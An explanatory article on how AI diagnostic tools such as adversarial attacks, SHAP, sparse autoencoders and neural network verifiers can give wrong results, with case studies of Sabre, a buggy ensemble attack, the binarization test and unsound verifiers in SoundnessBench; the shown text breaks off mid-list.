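# Reliability of the software used to diagnose AI models

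## What diagnostic tools do and how they can be wrong

Diagnostic tools are programs that report on an AI model's behaviour or internal workings. Some search for inputs that make the model fail. Others report which parts of an input, or of the model, produced an answer. Developers, auditors and regulators depend on these reports because the model is too large and obscure to inspect directly. But like other software, the tools have bugs and hidden assumptions, and errors in their reports are hard to detect because the model is so obscure.

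### Why nobody can check a model by reading it

In an ordinary program, an engineer writes the rules and a colleague can read them. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Practices of Testing Machine Learning Software in the Wild*, contrast this with machine learning, where an algorithm infers the rules from training data. They point out that this makes it hard for engineers to reason about what the system will do, and therefore to test it.

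A neural network consists of code and parameters, also called weights. The code specifies the order of the arithmetic, such as which numbers to multiply, which to add, and where to pass the result. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets them. Nearly everything that people worry about is in the weights. The code is short. Version 4.54 of transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models, cut the code for the standard Llama models (Meta's open language models) to 500 lines, according to the release notes in *pypi transformers 4.54.0*. Those lines take an afternoon to read, and they are the same for a model that refuses to help a poisoner and a model that agrees to.

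Somebody who read a model's weights would learn almost nothing, since a single weight has no meaning by itself. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral that the transformers library added in October 2026, has 1 trillion weights, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Reading one per second would take more than 31,000 years. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

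A model cannot be tested on every possible input, because there are too many. A small colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. If every value can move by up to 8 steps in either direction, a change most people would barely see, the number of possible variants of the photo has about 3,780 digits. So people write software that searches the variants without trying them all, or that examines the network's internal workings while it runs.

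### Robustness tools and interpretability tools

A robustness tool tests whether small or hostile changes to the input make the model fail. The most common kind is an adversarial attack, which searches for a slightly changed input that the model gets wrong. For example, an attack might start with a photo of a cat that an image classifier labels correctly. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error the most. It shifts all the pixels slightly in those directions and repeats the process, keeping each pixel within a set limit of its original value, such as 8 brightness steps. The attack succeeds if the label changes to a wrong one, such as "dog".

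Running the attack on a whole test set gives the model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still gets right when the attack may alter them within the limit. If the model labels 95 of 100 unaltered photos correctly and the attack finds altered versions of 50 of those 95 that fool it, the robust accuracy is 45%. Another robustness tool, the verifier, goes further and tries to prove that no input in a given region makes the model fail. Its value depends on soundness, which means that it never declares a false statement proved.

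Interpretability tools are used to find which inputs, features or internal components produce a model's output. SHAP, one of the best-known, gives every input a score. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, and the average for all applicants is 20%. SHAP might attribute +12 points to existing debt, +3 to age and −5 to income, which add up to the 10-point difference. Each score is the change in the model's output when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

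Other interpretability tools work on activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to represent those activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a feature and name it, for example "refusal" for a feature that is active when a chatbot declines a request.

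### Who acts on the reports

Developers use both families of tools while building a model and before releasing it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that interpretability could help developers locate the cause of a known fault so that it can be repaired, catch a model that gives acceptable answers for bad reasons, and predict failures before users encounter them. They acknowledge that many current methods are not good enough for these uses.

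Outside auditors are a more varied group. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools, a broader class that also includes frameworks and incident databases, and interviewed 35 practitioners at technology companies, government agencies, universities, consultancies and non-profits. They cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools such as fairness toolkits but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. So the tools are widely used, but auditors largely decide for themselves how to interpret the output.

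Regulators often see only a summary of the diagnostic results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes rules that rely on audits. New York City requires bias audits of software that screens job applicants. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain large models to share test results with the federal government. In the European Union, a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, which can determine whether they get redress. If an interpretability tool identifies the wrong cause, that person could lose the chance of redress.

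Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, outsiders who examined the leading proprietary systems mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs and read outputs. Gradient-based attacks and most activation-reading tools need access to the model's internals. Where outsiders lack that access, these tools' findings come from the developer, and an auditor who doubts them cannot rerun the tools.

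### False clearance, false alarm and the oracle problem

A diagnostic tool can give a false clearance, reporting that nothing is wrong when something is, and a company may release a flawed model as a result. It can also give a false alarm, reporting a flaw or feature that is not there. Developers can then waste months on repairs, or credit the model with reasoning it does not do.

A successful adversarial attack produces a witness, an output that anyone can check without trusting the tool. For example, a reader can feed the altered cat photo to the classifier and see the label. If the label is wrong, the attack worked, even if its code has bugs. Failed attacks produce no witness, and neither do most interpretability results, whether they report a feature or its absence. This is one reason attacks and interpretability tools need different tests.

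Without a witness, the user has to test the tool itself, which raises a severe form of a well-known difficulty in software testing. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function answers "no" for 1900, the tester needs a test oracle, a way to determine the correct output, to judge that answer. The calendar rule works as the oracle here: years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the term "test oracle problem" for the general challenge of distinguishing correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input.

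When the program under test is a diagnostic tool, its input is a whole model and its output is a report such as "no hidden refusal mechanism in this layer". The oracle would have to be someone who already knows what is in that layer, in which case nobody would need the tool.

Researchers usually check a diagnostic tool by testing it on models whose contents they already know. A positive control is a run on a model known to contain what the tool should find. If the tool finds nothing there, its negative results on other models can't be trusted. A negative control is a run on a model known to contain nothing the tool should find, such as an untrained network, whose weights are still random numbers. Any learned feature the tool reports there is a false positive. Researchers also apply these controls to single layers and single measurements, by planting or removing something inside a model and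 checking that the reading changes.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes an instrument that measured how far a direction in a model's activations lay within a chosen set of directions. At one position in the text, the instrument read "absent". But a positive control, a direction that should have scored high, scored lower than a random direction, so the "absent" reading carried no information. The note collects six failures that looked like findings until someone checked the instrument.

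Controls can also fail. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of Pythia, a family of small open language models, the experimenters removed the direction in the activations that most raises the model's score for a given word, then checked whether their test detected the loss. It did in 79% and 100% of cases at two layers of the 160-million-parameter model. The removal did not work as intended at one layer of the 410-million-parameter model, where in 93% of cases it damaged the prediction of that word less than it damaged predictions elsewhere. The experimenters did not use the control on that model.

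The oracle is usually code as well. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, reports 12 defects in the project's own test oracles. One test had no expected result on file, so the test runner silently skipped it. The AI agent noticed others only because it saw an error line directly followed by a success line. The paper calls a false pass the "most dangerous output an oracle can produce" because the agent trusts it.

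### Four ways a tool misleads

The simplest way a diagnostic tool can be wrong is through a coding error, where the program does not do what its author meant. Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, seemed about three times as robust as the best alternatives. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, corrected one line of the evaluation code, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

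A program with no bugs can also give misleading results if the method it implements is invalid. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calculates exact SHAP scores for a small model by hand, which rules out software bugs and approximation errors. The only feature relevant to the prediction gets a score of 0, while the irrelevant features get nonzero scores. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to some irreducible set of inputs that is enough to determine the prediction. SHAP scores measure average influence, which is different, but a loan applicant who sees a 0 beside "income" will conclude that income did not matter.

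*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions predictive of social emotions. According to the paper, feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

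A sound tool can also fail when someone uses it outside the conditions it suits. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers identified a "refusal" feature from a model's activations on chat-formatted text. The feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. The type of model can matter too. TransformerLens, a library for reading and altering activations, was developed around language models that score every word in a vocabulary. A reward model, which developers use to grade another model's answers, outputs a single grade instead. *reward-lens* (2026) points out that the library's high-level functions assume a vocabulary, so they do not fit reward models.

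Finally, a tool can fall behind the software it depends on. Version 4.54 of transformers, which shortened the Llama code, also changed what a layer returns. Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple, a bundle whose first item was the array of activations, but now they return the array itself. Old analysis code that takes the first item therefore gets only the activations for the first text in the batch. According to *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Dumas's own library, which runs checks each time it loads a model, caught the problem on the first day. In March 2025, SHAP's maintainers also fixed incorrect scores for missing data that had appeared with new versions of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026).

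Each kind of failure needs a different fix. A coding error needs to be corrected, an invalid method needs to be replaced, a tool used beyond its limits needs narrower claims about what it can do, and an outdated tool needs to be updated. In every case, though, the user sees a plausible output. A broken attack still reports a robust accuracy between 0 and 100%, and SHAP still reports a score for every input.

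The worst errors come from silent bugs, which let a program keep running and return wrong results. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes them from crash bugs, which stop the program or make it hang. Silent bugs are common. Among 28 reproduced bug reports about programs in PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library, *torchtest2* (2026) counts 13 that raise an error message, 9 that are silent and 6 that were really questions. These are mostly bugs in code that trains models, where a silent mistake may show up later as a model that performs badly. Diagnostic tools lack this check because their users do not know what the tools should have found.

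Users of diagnostic tools are left to judge a report by whether it seems believable, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) examines the failure of two explanation methods for language models, one of them based on attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. Both methods looked plausible under the standard evaluation tools, and the researchers found the flaws in their premises only after adding diagnostic controls.

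## Attack code with bugs: the Sabre defence and the test that catches such errors

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, which are changes to a model or its inputs meant to stop adversarial attacks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, write that only a handful held up. Typically, the inventors attacked their own model, the attack mostly failed, and they published a high robust accuracy. Then somebody else broke the model with a better attack. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences from a single conference depended on misleading gradients, and that a later team broke thirteen more. In all these cases, the original attack had made the model seem more robust than it was.

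### How a gradient-based attack works

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the method in the cat example, which repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels. Researchers normally scale brightness values from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 brightness steps becomes 8/255, or about 0.03.

In each round, the code runs the current image through the model and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. The gradient is how fast the loss would rise as each pixel got brighter. The code changes every pixel by a fixed step, making it brighter where the gradient is positive and darker where it is negative. A final operation, the projection, moves any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest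 edge of that range.

With x for the original image, xₜ for the image after t rounds, y for the correct label, L for the loss, α for the step size and ε for the limit, one round is:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the step is 3, the limit is 8 and the gradient stays positive. The pixel goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108, and it stays there. The projection always measures the limit from the original value, 100. If the code measured from the latest value instead, the pixel could keep rising past 108.

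### Gradient masking

PGD uses only the gradient to decide where to search. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence as masking its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples, the altered inputs that fool the model. These inputs still exist, but PGD does not find them.

Rounding is one way this happens. A model can assign the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then 0, so PGD can run for a thousand rounds and return the original photo, which the evaluation script will count as having survived the attack.

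Randomness can have a similar effect. If a defence adds fresh noise to every input, the gradient changes from one run to the next, so the attack's steps keep changing direction. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.

Many defences also clean the image before classifying it, for example by filtering or compressing it, and some cleaning steps have no useful gradient. Rounding each pixel to a coarser scale is one example, since a tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. Attacks usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains. The attack runs the real cleaning step when it computes the model's answer, but replaces that step with a simple function when it computes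 the gradient, typically one that returns its input unchanged.

That works as long as the cleaning step changes the image only a little. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA was fairly effective against blurring filters and JPEG compression because they kept the image close to the original. Diffusion-based purifiers changed it too much. They add noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove it, which alters the structure of even a clean photo, so the stand-in no longer resembles the real step. Early evaluations of such purifiers overestimated their robustness. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), two later evaluations put their robust accuracy at 46.84% and 45.83%. The higher figure came from researchers who recommended computing the full gradient.

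A serious evaluation therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. So evaluators have to write new attack code for nearly every defence, and new code tends to have bugs.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected the mistakes that had already ruined evaluations and turned them into a checklist. Several of the checks need nothing but the reported numbers, because some results are impossible if the attack works:

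- A larger limit must never make an attack less successful, since every image allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed.
- An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step.
- An attack that uses the model's gradients should beat one that sees only its outputs.
- Doubling the number of rounds should not help. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- With no limit at all, the attack should succeed every time, if only by turning the photo into a real photo of something else.

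The checklist also includes an argument about attacks that can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Such an attack can set every pixel to 0.5, which is middle grey, and so turn every photo in the test set into the same grey square. The model then has to give them all the same label, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, no defence can be right more than 10% of the time.

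Carlini and colleagues warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item, while some of the strongest known defences do not.

### Sabre

Sabre filters noise out of an image before a classifier labels it. IEEE S&P, a major computer security conference, accepted the Sabre paper for 2024. By then the checklist had been public for five years. Even so, Carlini found two results in Sabre's evaluation that could not be right.

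With a limit of 0.5, Sabre's reported accuracy was 92.66%. This is the grey-square case, where guessing is the best any model can do.

Accuracy also rose under attack, from 83.57% on unaltered images to 95.68% on attacked ones. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so correctly measured accuracy under attack can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images. A rise means the attack is pushing some images towards the correct label.

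Both results suggested gradient masking, which Carlini traced to the bug in the evaluation code. Fixing one line of that code reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

Sabre's authors responded by adding a component that the published paper had not described. The new code also contained a bug, and when Carlini changed one more line, robust accuracy fell below the baseline. Carlini posted the critique on 6 May 2024, and the authors then changed the defence again. Carlini disabled one line while the attack was running, and robust accuracy fell back to 0%. Disabling part of a defence while searching for altered images is legitimate if those images then fool the complete defence. A third revision also failed. Carlini revised the critique on 27 May and 1 July.

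After a few rounds of this, the name "Sabre" refers to several different programs. A robust accuracy figure applies to one version of a defence under one version of an attack, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which versions were used.

The first bug was simple to fix because Sabre's code was public. Many errors of this kind probably remain because few people look for them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, one re-evaluated earlier proposals. They also mention that researchers re-evaluating one conference's defences spent five times longer re-implementing them than testing their security.

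Researchers running an attack sometimes notice the warning sign themselves. In *Keep It Real* (2025), they attacked a diffusion-based purifier using gradients from a second network meant to imitate it. The model's accuracy was 69% under attack, higher than without one. The attack did about as well as adding random noise, so the researchers concluded that their gradients carried no usable signal and did not accept 69% as a measure of the purifier's robustness. A second attack, which took two days on two high-end graphics processors, lowered their estimate of its worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

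### An attack that exceeded its limit

Errors in attack code can also make a defence look worse than it is. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that takes in several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its internal layers. It seemed to do well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photos with 10 and 100 classes. When the researchers attacked it, the resulting changes to the image also made sense to people, which they presented as a by-product of robustness.

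Zhang and colleagues retrained the defence from the published code. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, its robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, in line with the results originally reported for that code. But a plot of the loss showed a spiky surface on which gradient steps get stuck. Causes included the defence's randomness and its rule for combining layers, which ranks the layers' adjusted scores for each class and keeps only the third-highest. Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a plain average, attacked the simpler model, and used the resulting images as starting points for an attack on the real one. They reported that robust accuracy fell to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

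Those two figures were wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains why. The PGD function correctly kept each pixel within 8 steps of the image it received. But the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round passed its altered image to the next as if it were the original. When Fort reran the code, the largest change to any pixel was 8 steps after the first round, about 15.8 after the second, 23.6 after the third and 30.5 after the fourth. After 20 rounds it could reach 160 steps, or 0.63 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is more than enough to turn any photo grey.

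Fort had tried to reproduce the attack with a separate implementation that tracked the size of the changes. The results did not match, so Fort read the attackers' code. Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024. Two days later the senior author, Florian Tramèr, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake" and apologised.

With the limit enforced, Zhang and colleagues' attack still reduces robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10, roughly what guessing would achieve, and to 14% on CIFAR-100. The bug made the attack look stronger than it was, but the defence still fails. In the corrected paper, they thank Fort and check the results with a separate script. Fort reports a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100, but for a stronger version of the model that uses all 54 layers, so the two results do not conflict.

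Fort also questions the 8-step limit. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled the model within that limit, one altered from a house to a road and the other from the sea to a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people chose the same class as the model. If this is common, some "successful" attacks change what is in the picture, and robust accuracy understates how often the model is right. Two images shown to one audience are weak evidence that it is common.

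*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defences, relies on anyone being able to verify a break by computing the model's accuracy on the adversarial images. That check would have passed in the Sabre case, because the model did mislabel the images. Verifying a break also requires subtracting the original image from the altered one and checking that the largest difference is within the allowed limit. This takes about one line of code and does not depend on the attack.

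Fort had an obvious reason to look for the error, since the result counted against Fort's own defence. The inventors of a defence have no such reason to question an attack that is too weak, because it gives the result they hoped for.

### The same attack in two libraries

Many evaluators take attacks from public libraries instead of writing their own. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is safe by running 102 available implementations of 20 attacks, all under the same cap on the number of queries to the model. It found five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from finishing.

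The comparison plots a model's accuracy against the size of the allowed change. A strong attack makes accuracy drop early, leaving little area under the curve. Taking the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each photo gives the curve of an imaginary best attack. An attack's "optimality" is the area it removes as a share of the area the best attack removes. For example, if the area would be 9 with no attack, the best attack might reduce it to 4 and the attack under test to 7.7. The tested attack removes 1.3 out of a possible 5, so its optimality is 26%.

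APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in a library called AdvLib and 26% in another called ART. They say such gaps often come from small details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. The model would have looked more robust to a developer who used ART, and nothing in the output would have pointed to the library as the cause.

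A ranking like this helps people avoid bad code, but it only compares the attacks tested with each other, and all of them could miss the same adversarial examples. It is also based on nine networks, and an attack that scored well on those can still fail on a new defence that masks its gradients, as AutoAttack did on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's.

### The binarization test

The 2019 checklist suggests building deliberately broken models and checking that the attack succeeds against them. Zimmermann and colleagues turned this into a procedure that works on the defence under evaluation. This test is a positive control for attacks, similar to planting counterexamples to test verifiers.

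The test starts with one photo and the defended network, and keeps every layer except the last. It generates 999 random variants of the photo inside the limit, plus one at the edge, where every pixel has moved up or down by the full amount allowed. It runs them all through the network and trains a new last layer to output 0 for the photo and the inner variants and 1 for the variant at the edge. If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the test skips the photo.

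The resulting classifier has only two answers, which is why this is called the binarization test. It labels the photo "0" and at least one image within the limit "1", so an adversarial example certainly exists. The evaluator now runs the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier. If the attack finds no adversarial example, the attack is at fault.

The evaluator repeats this for many photos (512 in the paper). The score is the share of photos for which the attack finds an adversarial example within the limit, so a score of 0.04 means it failed on 96% of them. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95 to pass.

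A high score means little if the planted example is easy to find, so the evaluator also tries random variants and records how often one of them works. The evaluator can make the task harder by training on more inner variants or by moving the boundary between "0" and "1" closer to the planted image. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the task easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack has failed if it never reaches that rate, and reaching it is not evidence that the attack works if random search does about as well.

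Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. For these defences, the test includes a planted example that the detector accepts. But a detector built for the original task may reject almost nothing in the test's new task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The attack must therefore also pass an inverted version of the test, in which it has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects.

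Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of them, nine of which other researchers had already broken. Nobody had yet broken the other two, by Sarkar and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues.

The attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence scored 0.04 because of a bug involving the batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations using their average and spread. A network computes these statistics from each batch of images during training, and the code should freeze them afterwards. Here it did not, so the model changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

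Yang and colleagues' defence includes a detector, which the original attack did not account for. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that fools the classifier while keeping the image's internal features close to those of an ordinary image. Their attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Zhang and colleagues later ran the test on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, using the original evaluation code. It passed for just 60% of images.

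| Defence | Score of the original attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 0.04 | 60.15% | 1% or less |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.26 regular, 0.63 inverted | 99% | below 12% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 62% | 11% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 48% | 14% |

The score shows only whether the attack was good enough for its failures to count as evidence of robustness. It does not predict how far robust accuracy will fall. Sabre's original evaluation would probably have failed the test too, since the test runs the same attack code, including the bug, on a model with a known weakness.

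### What the test misses

Two of the 13 original evaluations passed the test even though they were flawed. In one of them, for a defence by Sen and colleagues, the attack worked, but the evaluation gave it the label the model had predicted instead of the true one. The attack therefore pushed each image away from the model's prediction, and if that prediction was already wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. The binarization test can't detect this error because its two-answer classifier is always right about the unaltered image, so the predicted and true labels are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to an integration bug in ordinary software, where a function works but another part of the program calls it with the wrong arguments.

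The other was a defence by Zhang and Wang. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the photos, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not lower that rate. The test was so easy that it could not be used to distinguish a weak attack from a strong one.

The test can also miss gradient masking caused by the last layer, because it replaces that layer. Zimmermann and colleagues partly allow for this by rescaling the new layer's outputs to the range of the old one. They say evaluators have to adapt the test for defences that do not end in a simple linear layer, and for some designs this may be impossible.

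A pass is therefore necessary but not sufficient. It shows that the attack found one planted example in a simplified task, and the real model's weaknesses may be harder to find. A failed test does not prove that the defence is weak or that the attack is useless. For four of the 13 defences, even the improved attacks fell short of a full pass but still broke the defence.

The test is also meant to catch only attacks that are too weak. To catch an attack that breaks the rules, like the one that reached 160 steps, the evaluator has to measure the altered images.

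### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Few later papers seem to have adopted the binarization test, though the paper by Zhang and colleagues did. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists gradient masking as a problem on which methods are "still evolving". It finds no single procedure that covers ordinary models, randomised ones, models that combine text and images, and AI agents.

Recent papers do check for gradient masking, but often by looking for the warning signs from the 2019 checklist. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) presents a training method called HICAT. It reports that HICAT's accuracy held up better than that of rival methods when the number of attack steps was raised from 10 to 500 and when several loss functions were tried. This is good evidence that the attack was not too short. These tests would not reveal a gradient that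 is zero, or one that points the wrong way for all of those loss functions, because adding steps does not help if every step is useless.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests its defence with attacks that need no gradient. They succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, no more often than the gradient-based attacks, and the paper treats this consistency as a sign of genuine robustness. But attacks that stop too early would also give consistent results. Square and HopSkipJump, two of the gradient-free attacks, averaged only 2,847 and 1,923 queries. Carlini and colleagues note that such attacks can need more than 100,000 on images, though malware is a different kind of input and may need fewer.

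*Fluently Lying* (2026) checks for gradient masking in EMS-YOLO, an object detector, by comparing a direct attack with adversarial examples made on a different model. When a defence masks its gradients, examples from another model often work better than a direct attack. On EMS-YOLO the direct attack had a strong effect and the examples from the other model had almost none, which counts against masking. The paper leaves a full adaptive evaluation, including the complete AutoAttack package, to future work.

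## Verifiers that proved false statements

A verifier is meant to prove that no input within a given limit fools a model. A failed attack can't prove this, because a better attack might have succeeded. Several leading verifiers have produced false proofs. Researchers test verifiers on networks such as those that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, where a false proof could make a dangerous network appear safe.

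### What a verifier tries to prove

A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be the original image, y its correct label, ε the limit, and fᵢ(x) the score of class i for an image x. The margin h(x) is the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

h(x) = min { f_y(x) − fᵢ(x) : i ≠ y }

The verifier has to prove this statement:

h(x) > 0 for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

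The condition on x means that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. An image in this region with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample, also called an adversarial example.

Verifiers often begin with an attack such as PGD, because a counterexample quickly disproves the claim being checked. If the attack finds nothing, the verifier starts the slower work of proving that no counterexample exists. It uses bound propagation, which takes the range of values allowed for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the lowest margin these ranges allow is above zero, the proof is complete.

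Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its margin is 1.5 − a − b. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound doesn't prove that the margin is always positive, although it is. The bound is too low because a and b can't both be 1.

One remedy is branching, which splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the statement holds. Verifiers can split on an input's range, as here, or on whether a hidden neuron is active.

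The other remedy is to use bounds that depend on x. When x is between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, so a + b is at most 1, which proves without splitting that the margin is at least 0.5. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear bounds of this kind with branching and run on graphics processors.

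A method can be sound in theory, meaning that it never declares a false statement proved, while the program that implements it is unsound. Suppose the margin in the example were 0.9 − a − b. The statement would then be false, since the margin is −0.1 at x = 1. But a verifier with a bug that capped every neuron at 0.8 would find a margin of at least 0.1 in both cases and declare the statement proved. If the bug made the bounds too wide rather than too tight, the verifier would only miss some proofs. Skipping a case is as dangerous as making a bound too tight, because the skipped case may contain the counterexample.

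### Marabou's perfect score in 2023

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Verifiers normally supply nothing to check when they claim a proof, so the organisers accept the claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. This catches false proofs when counterexamples are easy to find, but if no tool finds one, the organisers cannot distinguish a false proof from a correct one.

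The 2023 competition included a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers built on the attention mechanism that language models use. The team behind α,β-CROWN, one of the competing verifiers, proposed the benchmark. To make it challenging, the team removed images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample and images that a simple bound method could verify.

Marabou, another competitor, reported verifying 100% of them, and no participant found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The competition's cross-checking had not exposed the error because the benchmark's design had removed the cases most likely to contradict Marabou's proofs. The α,β-CROWN team now warns that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

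### How SoundnessBench hides counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built networks for which they already knew certain statements were false. This is a positive control for verifiers, similar to the binarization test for attacks, but it also requires that ordinary attacks fail to find the planted counterexample. Otherwise the verifier would report it at the start and never run the code that constructs proofs.

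Each network is small and classifies random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers into two classes. For each network, Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples for 10 inputs and none for another 10, so that developers could not assume every statement was false. To create a counterexample, they moved every number in the input up or down at random by 98% to 100% of the limit. The altered input therefore lies near a corner of the allowed region, which has about 4 × 10²² corners when the input has 75 numbers.

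Training then has two objectives:

- The first makes the network misclassify the planted input. Standard training would keep increasing the wrong class's lead, which would make the counterexample easier for attacks to find, so this objective stops pushing once the lead reaches 0.01.
- The second makes the network classify everything else in the region correctly. In every round, a PGD attack looks for inputs that fool the network, and the network trains on what the attack finds.

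The objectives conflict because the network must be wrong at one point and right almost everywhere near it. Zhou and colleagues found that training the network to resist one altered input often made it vulnerable again to earlier ones, so they trained on all the altered inputs from the latest 300 rounds. In a test on four network settings, training only on the newest altered input produced no hidden counterexamples, while training on the latest 300 rounds kept an average of between 5.8 and 10 of the 10 planted counterexamples hidden.

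After training, they attacked each network again, this time with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. They discarded every planted case in which an attack found a counterexample, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks. The regions of wrong answers are tiny. In one network with a limit of 0.5, changing the planted input by 0.00026 was enough, on average, to restore a correct answer.

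### Which verifiers failed

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds for each statement. They tried α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits on neurons and one that splits the input range. Three tools declared false statements proved, on five of the 26 networks:

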